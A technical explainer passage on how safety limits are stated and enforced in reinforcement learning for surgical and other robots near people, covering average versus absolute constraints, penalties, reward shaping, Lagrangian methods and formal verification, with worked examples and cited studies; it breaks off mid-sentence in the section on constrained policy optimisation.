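# Soft and hard safety constraints in reinforcement learning for robots that work near people or tissue

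## How a safety limit is stated for a robot that learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that measures its progress, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. Roboticists use it for motions that are hard to write down as rules, such as handling soft tissue that stretches and shifts under an instrument. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. It matters most for robots that work close to people or inside them: surgical arms, endoscopes, robotic ultrasound probes, and industrial arms that share a workspace with staff.

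Research on reinforcement learning for surgical robots is still at an early stage. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies and found no report of a robot running a reinforcement learning policy autonomously in a living human. Most of the evidence came from simulation, and fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety-constrained methods, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulation.

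### An instrument and a blood vessel

Suppose a surgical robot has to move the tip of an instrument through soft tissue to a target, and a large blood vessel lies close to the direct path. Light pressure on the tissue is tolerable in small amounts because the tissue recovers, but the tip must never enter the vessel. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, treat major vessels and nerve bundles as absolute forbidden regions and model each region as a sphere or a cylinder. For a sphere with centre $x_c$ and radius $\rho$, a tip at position $x$ is outside the region when $\|x - x_c\|^2 - \rho^2 > 0$.

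At each time step $t$, the robot observes a state $s_t$, which here might include the position and orientation of the tip, a force reading and the location of the vessel. It then takes an action $a_t$, such as a small velocity command. The policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action from what it observes. Each run produces a trajectory, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ Runs of the same policy can differ because tissue responds unevenly and many policies choose actions partly at random.

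The robot receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ at each step for progress on its task, such as how much closer the tip has moved to the target. During training, the robot tries to maximise the sum of rewards over a run. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives a reward that arrives $t$ steps into the run a weight of $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less.

The cost $c(s_t, a_t)$ is a number, separate from the reward, that records unsafe events. In the simplest version, it is 1 at every step the tip spends inside the vessel and 0 otherwise, but it can also grow with the depth of the intrusion. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines the cost as $\max(h(s), 0)$, where $h(s)$ is positive exactly when the state breaks the rule. Pressure on tissue can have its own cost. A violation is any step at which the robot breaks a requirement, whether by entering the vessel or by pressing harder than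 a stated force. Keeping the cost separate, rather than including it in the reward as a penalty, lets the designer set a separate limit on it.

### The average limit and the absolute one

The commonest way to state the limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The policy maximises expected reward while expected total cost stays at or below a cost limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

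The alternative keeps the same objective and requires zero cost at every step, with probability one:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[\,c(s_t,a_t) = 0 \ \text{for every } t\,\big] = 1 .$$

The two problems differ because the CMDP limits an average, written $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$, over all the trajectories that the policy can produce. Without discounting, a policy that enters the vessel for a single step in one run out of ten meets a limit of $d = 0.1$ for steps inside the vessel. So does a policy that enters in one run out of a thousand and stays inside for a hundred steps. Both are admissible in the CMDP, where the one that earns more reward ranks higher. Neither is admissible under the second problem, however well it performs the task.

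A limit that allows some cost is reasonable for pressure on tissue. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) reserve positive cost limits for costs such as battery use and wear, which are acceptable if they stay infrequent. They reject such limits for robots that could collide with people, because they consider no amount of catastrophic failure acceptable. They also note that the usual limit in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated test tasks, is 25, and that such a figure works more like an algorithm setting than a description of what safety requires.

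The robot may break a soft constraint sometimes, as long as the average or the probability of violations stays within a limit. It must satisfy a hard constraint at every step of every run.

Several other forms lie between these two problems. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ones. Four of them, given below in slightly simplified notation, allow quite different behavior near the vessel.

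| Requirement | Form | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c(s_t,a_t)] \le d_t$ for every $t$ | Entry at any step, if few enough runs have one at that step |
| Total cost in every run | $\mathbb{P}[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d] = 1$ | Some time inside the vessel in every run, up to a fixed budget |
| Probability of any entry | $\mathbb{P}[\text{some } s_t \text{ in the vessel}] \le \delta$ | Entry in a fraction $\delta$ of runs, for any length of time |
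| Cost at each step of every run | $\mathbb{P}[c(s_t,a_t) \le d_t] = 1$ for every $t$ | No entry, if $d_t = 0$ |

Neither "at every step" nor "with probability one" is enough on its own to make a constraint hard. The first can still apply to an average over runs, and the second can apply to a budget for the total over a run. The constraint on the vessel needs both, with a threshold of zero. For pressure, a budget that every run must meet may be better than a CMDP, which limits only the expected total. Each run involves a different patient, and a robot could stay within an expected total while pressing far too hard on one patient if it were gentle enough with the others.

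An average limit partly controls the probability of harm. When the cost is 1 for each step inside the vessel, the probability of ever entering cannot exceed the expected number of steps inside. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the different forms of constraint. A limit of 0.01 on the expected number of steps therefore keeps the probability of entry at or below one in a hundred. Discounting weakens this bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one step inside the vessel at step 200 adds about 0.13 to the discounted cost, so a policy could enter at that point in about seven runs out of a hundred and still meet a limit of 0.01.

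In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) distinguish three levels of safety: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the system is only encouraged to meet. They define the second level for each time step, and a per-step probability can make a whole run look safer than it is. If an instrument's tip stays out of a blood vessel with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, it will enter the vessel at least once in about 63% of 1,000-step runs.

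### What is required, and how it is secured

"Soft" and "hard" also have a second use. Suppose a policy is trained under a CMDP with a cost limit of zero. Its constraint is hard by the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), because the limit equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) would group the same policy with the soft-constraint methods, because the robot was free to try any action during training and no proof covers the result. The first classification depends on what the designer requires and the second on how the designer secures it, so readers need to check which one a paper means by "hard constraint".

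A designer can set a limit on an average, set a limit on a probability, or require that no violation ever occur. There are broadly three ways to meet this requirement.

During training, cost shapes the policy, often through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the policy exceeds its cost limit. Before the policy is used, engineers can check it with formal verification, a mathematical search that either proves a property for all inputs in a stated range or returns a counterexample, and they discard any policy that fails. While the robot runs, a safety filter can check each proposed action and replace unsafe ones. The interventions that Krasowski and colleagues survey need a model of the robot and its surroundings whose predictions cover everything the real system can do. They write that their methods do not apply where no such model exists.

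Any requirement can be combined with any of these means, but pairing an absolute requirement with training alone causes the most misunderstanding. Suppose an engineer assigns a cost of 1 to each step the instrument spends in the vessel, sets the limit to zero, trains until the cost disappears, and then sees no entries in 1,000 test runs. The requirement is absolute, but the evidence that the network meets it is only a sample. If the true rate of entry were three runs in a thousand, 1,000 runs would still all be clean about one time in twenty. The test runs also used the same simulated anatomy as the training runs. A vessel that takes a different course would put the network into states it has never encountered, and Krasowski and colleagues cite evidence that learned policies struggle in such states.

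In a simulated colonoscopy study, very few policies trained with a soft safety limit also met the hard one. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, trained networks to steer a capsule-shaped endoscope tip through simulated colons. They treated contact with the colon wall as a soft constraint, with a cost of 1 for each step of contact and a limit of 500. Perforation was the hard constraint, which they represented with four rules, one for each side of the camera image: the robot must not steer towards that side if it is very bright, which means that the wall is near. Training with the limit brought the average contact cost below 500, and the robot still reached the end of every colon. A verifier then showed that 3 of 300 policies from training with the cost limit obeyed all four rules for every input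 in the stated ranges, compared with none of 300 from training without it.

The 297 policies that broke at least one rule had not necessarily driven into a wall. The verifier searches for any brightness pattern in the range that triggers a forbidden move, including patterns that a real colon may never produce. In one policy trained without a cost limit, changing one of the sixteen brightness values by 0.18 turned a safe action into a dangerous one. Training with the limit targeted contact rather than the four rules, but it still reduced the number of policies that broke the rule about a bright upper edge from all 300 to 221. The verifier's search identified the three policies that obeyed every rule, which low average cost did not.

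Checking and intervention also have limits. Brunke and colleagues write that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the formal problem. If the engineer has drawn the no-go region a few millimetres away from the actual vessel, a filter that enforces that region perfectly will still protect the wrong tissue.

### Safety during learning, and the use of simulation

A limit on the finished policy does not restrict the training runs that produced it. Brunke and colleagues want safety both during and after learning, because certification depends on the finished policy, while safety during learning avoids costly damage to hardware and improves convergence. Trial and error is poorly suited to keeping learning safe, since a policy that learns about the vessel only through cost has to enter the vessel, probably many times, before the cost can change its behaviour. *Directional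 Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that CMDP methods from machine learning cannot impose safety at every step of learning, because they guarantee it only at convergence, and then only probabilistically.

This matters more when the robot cannot undo its mistakes. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several meanings of "safe". One requires that the robot never reach an unsafe state. Another allows errors as long as the robot can always return to the states it came from. The second definition would allow light pressure on tissue, but neither would allow a torn vessel.

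One response is to keep the robot safe during both learning and operation. The methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey do this, given a valid model and a safe starting state. The other response is to allow violations during training, where they can't hurt anyone. Wagner and colleagues explicitly aim only to make the finished policy safe, and they assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft limits to shape training and a strict filter once the robot is in operation.

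Medical robotics has mostly moved to simulation. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) gives both cost and safety as motives for building surgical simulators. Learning also takes an enormous number of steps. Ou, Naheen and colleagues (2026), in *CRESSim-Neo*, describe a simulator that runs many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor, with tissue, fluids and synthetic ultrasound images. On a simple pole-balancing task, with 8,192 copies, it reaches about two million steps per second, far more practice than an operating theatre could supply. A simulator also has the exact position of every object, so it can register each entry into the vessel without error, unlike a camera in a bleeding wound.

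Ou and colleagues note that finite element models, which compute stress and strain in tissue most accurately, are often too slow for robot learning, so their simulator uses a faster but less accurate approximation. According to Shahid and colleagues, such approximations reproduce the shape of tissue as an instrument pulls it aside, but they do not capture haemorrhage or the way living tissue stiffens, differs by direction or depends on blood flow. For the instrument in the example, a simulated pressure cost can therefore be no more accurate than the simulated tissue.

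Transfer to real hardware varies accordingly. Across seven studies that Shahid and colleagues could compare, success rates ranged from 50 percentage points higher in simulation to 10 points higher on the real robot. *SimRetract* (2026), in which a robot takes over a retractor from a surgeon's hand, shows that a large drop in real performance may barely appear in simulation. Its policy, trained on simulated demonstrations rather than by trial and error, grasped the retractor in 94% of simulated cases and 90% of real ones. Without a mask that marks the instrument in the camera image, the rate fell to 88% in simulation and 22% on the real robot. These figures measure task success, not violations, but a violation rate measured in simulation depends on the same imperfect simulated tissue and images.

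## Putting safety into the reward

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs. With the cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ for steps inside the vessel, the robot trains on

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) - p\,c(s_t,a_t),$$

where $p$ is the size of the penalty. There is no cost limit. The policy maximises the new total, and the designer hopes that a policy with a high total is also a safe one.

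### Why engineers use penalties

Any algorithm that maximises reward can train on $r'$ without modification. It needs no model of the robot or the tissue, only a signal that a violation has occurred, which a simulator can provide. The trained policy doesn't need this signal, because it acts on its observations alone. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels*, Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues (2025) make this point about a robot that steers a wire through the arteries of the brain. Their simulator measures the force at the wire's tip during training, so a hospital would not need a force sensor.

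Penalties can also outperform more elaborate methods. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained simulated vehicles to follow paths designed to leave the safe region, so that a vehicle must give up some accuracy to stay safe. In a lane-keeping task, a large penalty kept all 10,000 test episodes safe. Of two common CMDP methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which applies the cost limit at each policy update, kept 64.2% of episodes safe, and a method with a Lagrange multiplier kept 30.0% safe. In a quadrotor task, the large penalty kept 99.9% of episodes safe, compared with 70.0% for CPO and 58.6% for the Lagrangian method.

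Penalties also have a theoretical justification. Under some conditions, a large enough penalty produces the best policy among those that never cause a violation. The size required depends on the task.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the instrument can reach its target by two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but punctures the vessel in one run out of a hundred. The slow route earns 8 and never punctures it. Assume the penalty $p$ applies once per puncture and there is no discounting. The fast route is then worth $10 - 0.01p$ on average, so the slow route is better only if $p$ exceeds 200. If the fast route punctures the vessel only once in a thousand runs, $p$ has to exceed 2,000.

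In general, the penalty must exceed the reward gap $\Delta R$ divided by the violation probability $q$:

$$p > \frac{\Delta R}{q}.$$

If the slow route carries some risk as well, $q$ is the difference between the two probabilities.

This makes a penalty hard to set in advance, because $q$ changes as the policy becomes more skilful. With a penalty of 1,000, the fast route is worth 0 when it punctures the vessel once in a hundred runs, so the slow route is better. Once the policy learns to cut that risk to one in a thousand, the fast route is worth 9 and is better again. The best policy still takes any shortcut whose extra reward exceeds the penalty multiplied by the added risk.

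### When a finite penalty is enough

The threshold stays finite if $q$ cannot become arbitrarily small. In a deterministic system, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a fixed rule for choosing actions either leads to failure from a given start or never does, and $q$ is 1 or 0. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that some finite penalty is then enough. With any larger penalty, every policy that is optimal for the penalised problem is also optimal for the hard-constrained problem.

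The proof also assumes that the reward is bounded and that the robot starts in the viable set, the states from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure forever. The last condition is that a robot that leaves the viable set reaches failure within a fixed number of steps.

The limit on the time to failure matters because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a version of the problem in which this is easy to see. A robot that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every later step. Suppose that all other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps. At best, the unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on. Staying safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is therefore better whenever

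$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

This is again a reward gap divided by a small number, in this case the discount weight at the time of failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, $C$ must exceed about 1.9 if failure comes within 10 steps and about 193 if it can take 50. The threshold Massiani and colleagues derive grows exponentially in the same way. They advise penalising the earliest event after which failure is inevitable. For the instrument, that might be the moment it is moving too fast to stop before reaching the vessel.

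The penalty threshold also depends on how the designer writes the task reward. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated satellite must hold a fixed altitude without crashing or drifting out of radio range. With a reward only for resting at the target, any penalty above zero was enough. With a reward for being near the target at any speed, the satellite could still collect reward when it was already bound to fail, and the penalty had to reach 111.

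These results apply to optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for neural networks, in which changing the estimated value of one state also changes the estimates for others. They expect the results to extend to systems with random disturbances only if the robot can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If breathing can push the vessel onto a stationary instrument, the robot may have no way to guarantee that.

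Some popular algorithms, including the soft actor-critic (SAC) that Robertshaw and colleagues used, add a bonus for randomness to the objective. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show in *Viability of Future Actions* that the optimal policy then gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones, so no finite penalty removes the risk entirely. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, however, the most likely action in each state is safe. An engineer can therefore train the random policy and deploy only its most likely actions. The proof covers only deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions, so it does not extend to steering a wire through an artery.

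### Adding accumulated cost to the state

A safety limit may also apply to a whole run, such as a limit on total pressure. If a policy observes only position and force, its inputs don't include how much of that limit has already been used. Adding the running total to the state fixes this.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z_t$. It starts at $d$ and falls with each cost:

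$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. While $z_t$ is at least zero, the robot receives its usual reward. Once $z_t$ is negative, it receives $-n$ at each step instead. As $n$ grows without limit, the penalised problem approaches one in which every run must stay within budget with probability one. The change affects only the simulated environment, so unmodified learning algorithms can use it.

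Their double-pendulum test shows why this can be better than an average limit. CPO and a Lagrangian method both met the limit on average, but their policies favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and individual runs went well over budget. The augmented method had the best overall performance. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty, the policy left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. On a harder navigation task, a few runs of the full method still exceeded the budget. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

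Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, calculate the penalty needed to keep the probability of exceeding the budget at or below $\alpha$. They record accumulated cost in the state and subtract $pD$ from the total reward of any run whose total cost $D$ exceeds $d$. Let $R^*$ be the highest expected reward without any constraint, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ the highest when every run stays within budget. The best penalised policy must score at least $R_{\text{safe}}$, because a policy that never exceeds the budget incurs no penalty. Its reward before penalties is at most $R^*$, so its expected penalty is at most $R^* - R_{\text{safe}}$. Each run over budget incurs a penalty of at least $pd$, which gives

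$$pd\;\mathbb{P}(D>d) \le R^* - R_{\text{safe}}, \quad\text{so}\quad \mathbb{P}(D>d)\le\alpha \ \text{ if } \ p \ge \frac{R^*-R_{\text{safe}}}{\alpha d}.$$

With rewards of 10 and 8, a budget of 1 and $\alpha = 0.01$, the penalty weight is 200, as in the example with two routes. This weight guarantees that the policy meets the limit, though the policy may be more cautious than necessary. An infinite weight reproduces the stricter requirement that no run exceed the budget.

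### Why very large penalties hurt learning

A designer could therefore choose an enormous penalty in theory, but in practice the robot has to estimate the value of each action from a limited number of runs, and a rare, huge penalty makes those estimates noisy. With a penalty of 200 and a puncture in one run out of a hundred, it takes about 400 runs to estimate the fast route's average with a standard error of 1, which is half the reward gap between the routes. With a penalty of 2,000 and a puncture in one run out of a thousand, it takes about 4,000 runs for the same precision. A neural network also has to fit values near 10 and values near −2,000 at once, and a 1% error at −2,000 is ten times the reward gap.

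Sootla and colleagues observed something similar when they varied $n$. Increasing it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. They attribute the rise to numerical problems, since the task's own costs lay between 0 and 1. The differences were not large.

Large penalties can also teach a robot to stay still. Early in training, the robot might puncture the vessel once in a hundred runs even on the slow route. With a penalty of 2,000, that route is worth $8 - 20 = -12$ on average, while staying still is worth 0. If the robot learns to stay still, it never gets the practice that would make the slow route safe.

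In the lane-keeping task of Yun and colleagues, a small penalty kept only 1.8% of episodes safe, with a typical sideways error of 0.53 metres. A large penalty kept every episode safe but raised the error to 1.11 metres. Their own method, which corrects unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out, was also safe in every episode and had an error of 0.53 metres, so safety did not require the larger error. On the quadrotor, the larger penalty reduced accuracy much less, with position error rising from 1.00 to 1.14 metres.

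The sensible choice is therefore the smallest sufficient penalty. *ROSARL* (2023) estimates this penalty during training, and Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty weight as the measured cost changes.

### Why reward shaping cannot impose a limit

Designers often add other terms to the reward to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. A warning that grows as the instrument nears the vessel looks like a safety measure, but the best-known form of shaping cannot act as one. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

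$$F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at each step. Over a run that ends after $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the final potential must be zero, so shaping adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return. This constant is the same for every policy that starts from $s_0$.

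Suppose the designer gives states near the vessel a potential of −1,000 and all others a potential of zero. Moving close to the vessel then subtracts about 1,000 from the reward, and moving away adds it back, so the discounted total of these changes is exactly zero. The fast route is still worth 10 and the slow route 8, before any penalty for a puncture. Shaping can therefore help the robot find the best policy sooner, but it cannot change which policy is best.

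If a run ends inside the vessel and the designer leaves the potential there at −1,000, the final term no longer disappears but becomes an ordinary penalty of $1{,}000\gamma^T$, and the calculation of $\Delta R/q$ applies to it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based terms leave the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states with its qualifications: apart from rescaling the reward, no other added term based on transitions is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every task. A safety term has to change the optimal policy whenever that policy is unsafe, so it can't be potential-based.

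### When the best policy has to randomise

Fixed penalties have a different weakness when the designer accepts some risk. Suppose a CMDP allows the instrument to puncture the vessel in at most one run out of 200. The fast route punctures it in one run out of 100, so always taking that route breaks the limit. Always taking the slow route earns 8 and uses none of the allowed risk. The best policy chooses between the two routes at random with equal probability, earns 9 on average and exactly meets the limit.

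No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. The fast route is always better when the penalty is below 200, and the slow route is always better when it is above 200. At exactly 200 both are worth 8, so every mixture has the same value, including one that always takes the fast route. Massiani and colleagues (2021) give a small example with the same structure and conclude that penalties alone are unsuitable when the limit allows some risk. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, present a problem in which no weighted combination of rewards produces the desired policy. They solve it by adding the Lagrange multipliers to the state, so that the policy can respond as they change.

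*ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that the right fixed weights will solve a CMDP the "scalarization fallacy". It makes an exception for limits close to the lowest or highest value that any policy can reach. A limit of zero punctures is such a case, because always taking the slow route is optimal and the policy has no reason to randomise. In theory, a fixed penalty therefore works better for an absolute prohibition than for a limit that allows some violations, although engineers mostly think of penalties as a soft method.

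### A force penalty in simulated stroke treatment

Mechanical thrombectomy treats a stroke by removing the clot through the arteries. A doctor guides a fine wire and a thin tube, called a catheter, to the blocked vessel in the brain. Robertshaw and colleagues trained policies in simulation to do the last part of this navigation. They used vessel shapes from scans of ten patients for training and two others for testing.

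Their basic reward gave 1.0 for reaching the target, subtracted 0.005 at each step and included a small term for progress along the vessel. A combined version added a reward learned from a robotics engineer's demonstrations. The force penalty applied when the force at the wire's tip exceeded 0.85 newtons (N), just above the highest force in the demonstrations, and equalled 0.01 times the excess. The results on the two unseen patients were:

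| Reward | Force penalty | Success rate | Mean tip force | Time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 93% | 0.29 N | 8.1 s |
| Basic | Yes | 78% | 0.24 N | 4.5 s |
| Combined | No | 88% | 0.27 N | 13.6 s |
| Combined | Yes | 96% | 0.24 N | 7.0 s |

The penalty reduced the mean force with both rewards, but it lowered the success rate with one and raised it with the other. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the combined reward happened to balance its terms better. Each figure comes from 80 runs of the most successful saved version of the policy, which tends to inflate the success rates.

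Robertshaw and colleagues compare the highest of these mean forces, 0.29 N, with a proposed threshold of 1.5 N for vessel rupture. However, rupture depends on the peak force, which they report was 1.0 N or less across all evaluations. That leaves a smaller but still substantial margin. Policies trained without a force penalty also stayed at or below 1.0 N, so the study does not show that the penalty prevented any dangerous force.

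The penalty was also too small to rule out high forces. A step at 1.5 N would reduce the reward by 0.0065, barely more than the 0.005 deducted for the passing of time. Under the basic reward, the policy could press the wire at that force for 150 steps and lose less than the 1.0 it gained by reaching the target. Rupture had no penalty because the simulated vessel walls were rigid and could not tear. The finished policy also does not observe force, so if a real artery resisted more than the simulated ones, the policy could respond only to how the wire moved.

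## Limiting the average cost

The force penalty in the thrombectomy study, 0.01 times the excess force, does not correspond to any stated level of safety. With a CMDP, the designer first sets a limit, such as an average of 20 steps of firm contact with tissue per run, and training finds the weight on cost that produces this average.

### Why a limit is easier to set than a penalty

A cost limit has units that surgeons and engineers can discuss, such as steps of contact or newtons of excess force. Anyone can check whether the finished policy meets the limit by running it many times and averaging the cost. The limit also keeps its meaning when the task reward changes. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, a penalty must also grow tenfold to have the same effect, but a limit of 20 steps of contact can stay the same.

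Good penalty weights are hard to guess. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, argue that tuning them can be as hard as solving the learning problem, because there is no simple relation between a weight and the resulting cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give an example with a simulated four-legged robot that had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. The robot earned high reward but incurred enormous costs with a weight of 1, and it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5. Their CMDP method found a workable balance without a search over weights.

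Such results helped make the CMDP the usual starting point. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration and released Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety Gymnasium. They give the example of a robot injuring a person while exploring, an error they say should never happen, but a positive limit on average cost does not rule it out.

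### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost. The Lagrangian combines them with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Suppose that, for each policy, $\lambda$ takes the value that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a growing $\lambda$ drives $L$ towards minus infinity. If the policy meets the limit, the smallest value of $L$ is $J_r(\pi)$, at $\lambda = 0$. The CMDP is therefore the same problem as

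$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Lagrangian methods solve the dual problem, which reverses the order:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ L(\pi,\lambda).$$

This order is convenient because, for a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant. The inner problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, which is a penalty of size $\lambda$. The outer problem has only one variable for each cost limit. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c(\pi)-d)$, so a step downhill gives

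$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Training alternates between the two updates. It improves the policy for the current multiplier, measures the average cost over recent runs, and raises or lowers the multiplier accordingly.

Suppose firm contact helps the instrument make progress, and the best policy that averages $x$ steps of contact earns $x - x^2/80$. Without a limit, the best choice is 40 steps. With a multiplier $\lambda$, it is $40(1-\lambda)$ steps. The table shows training with a limit of 20 steps for two values of $\eta$.

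| Round | $\lambda$ with $\eta = 0.01$ | Contact steps | $\lambda$ with $\eta = 0.04$ | Contact steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 32.0 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 27.2 | 0.32 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 24.3 | 0.61 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 22.6 | 0.44 | 22.6 |

Both runs approach $\lambda = 0.5$ and 20 steps. Every policy along the way exceeds the limit with the smaller step size, while the larger one makes training alternate between policies that exceed the limit and policies that lose reward by staying too far below it. Near the limit, the final multiplier is also the approximate gain in reward from permitting one more step of contact, about 0.5.

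### When the reversed problem has the same answer

Reversing the order of a maximum and a minimum can change the result. The dual value is never lower than the true optimum, and the difference between them is the duality gap. In the earlier example, the fast route earns a reward of 10 but causes a puncture in 1% of runs, the safe slow route earns 8, and the limit is one puncture in 200 runs. The largest value of $L$ is $10 - 0.005\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 200 and $8 + 0.005\lambda$ when it is above. Its lowest point is 9, at $\lambda = 200$. If the robot can take each route in half of its runs, it also earns 9 on average, so there is no gap. If it had to take the same route every time, the best it could do within the limit would be 8, and the gap would be 1.

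Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for any CMDP in which the policy may choose any probability distribution over actions in each state, rewards and costs are bounded, and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. The last condition, called Slater's condition, fails for a limit of zero because costs here cannot be negative. The proof mixes policies, as in the example. For any two policies, a third can visit each state and action with a weighted average of their frequencies, so its reward and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, which together with Slater's condition makes the gap zero.

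Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that a constrained problem is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. But even the right multiplier may not determine the right policy, because policies can tie, as the two routes do at $\lambda = 200$.

A neural network cannot represent every possible policy. Suppose it can approximate any policy to within $\varepsilon$, measured as the total difference in action probabilities in the worst state. Then the dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most

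$$\big(B_r + \lambda^{*} B_c\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_r$ and $B_c$ are the largest reward and cost per step and $\lambda^{*}$ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With $B_r = B_c = 1$, $\lambda^{*} = 4$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 5, out of a largest possible total reward of 100.

Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use do not meet this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a single distribution. A bell curve over steering angles can't split its probability evenly between two routes without giving some to the tissue between them. The convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for every multiplier. In a small grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the gap vanished when an exact planner solved the inner problem.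 It shrank more slowly when each multiplier update followed a single step of policy learning, and it grew when the policy had to treat each large block of the grid as one state.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method is guaranteed to meet the limit only at convergence. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) applies the limit at every update, which requires predicting a new policy's cost before the robot has run that policy.

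The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$, which measures how much more future cost action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the current policy's average action there. For a new policy $\pi'$, the change in expected cost is exactly

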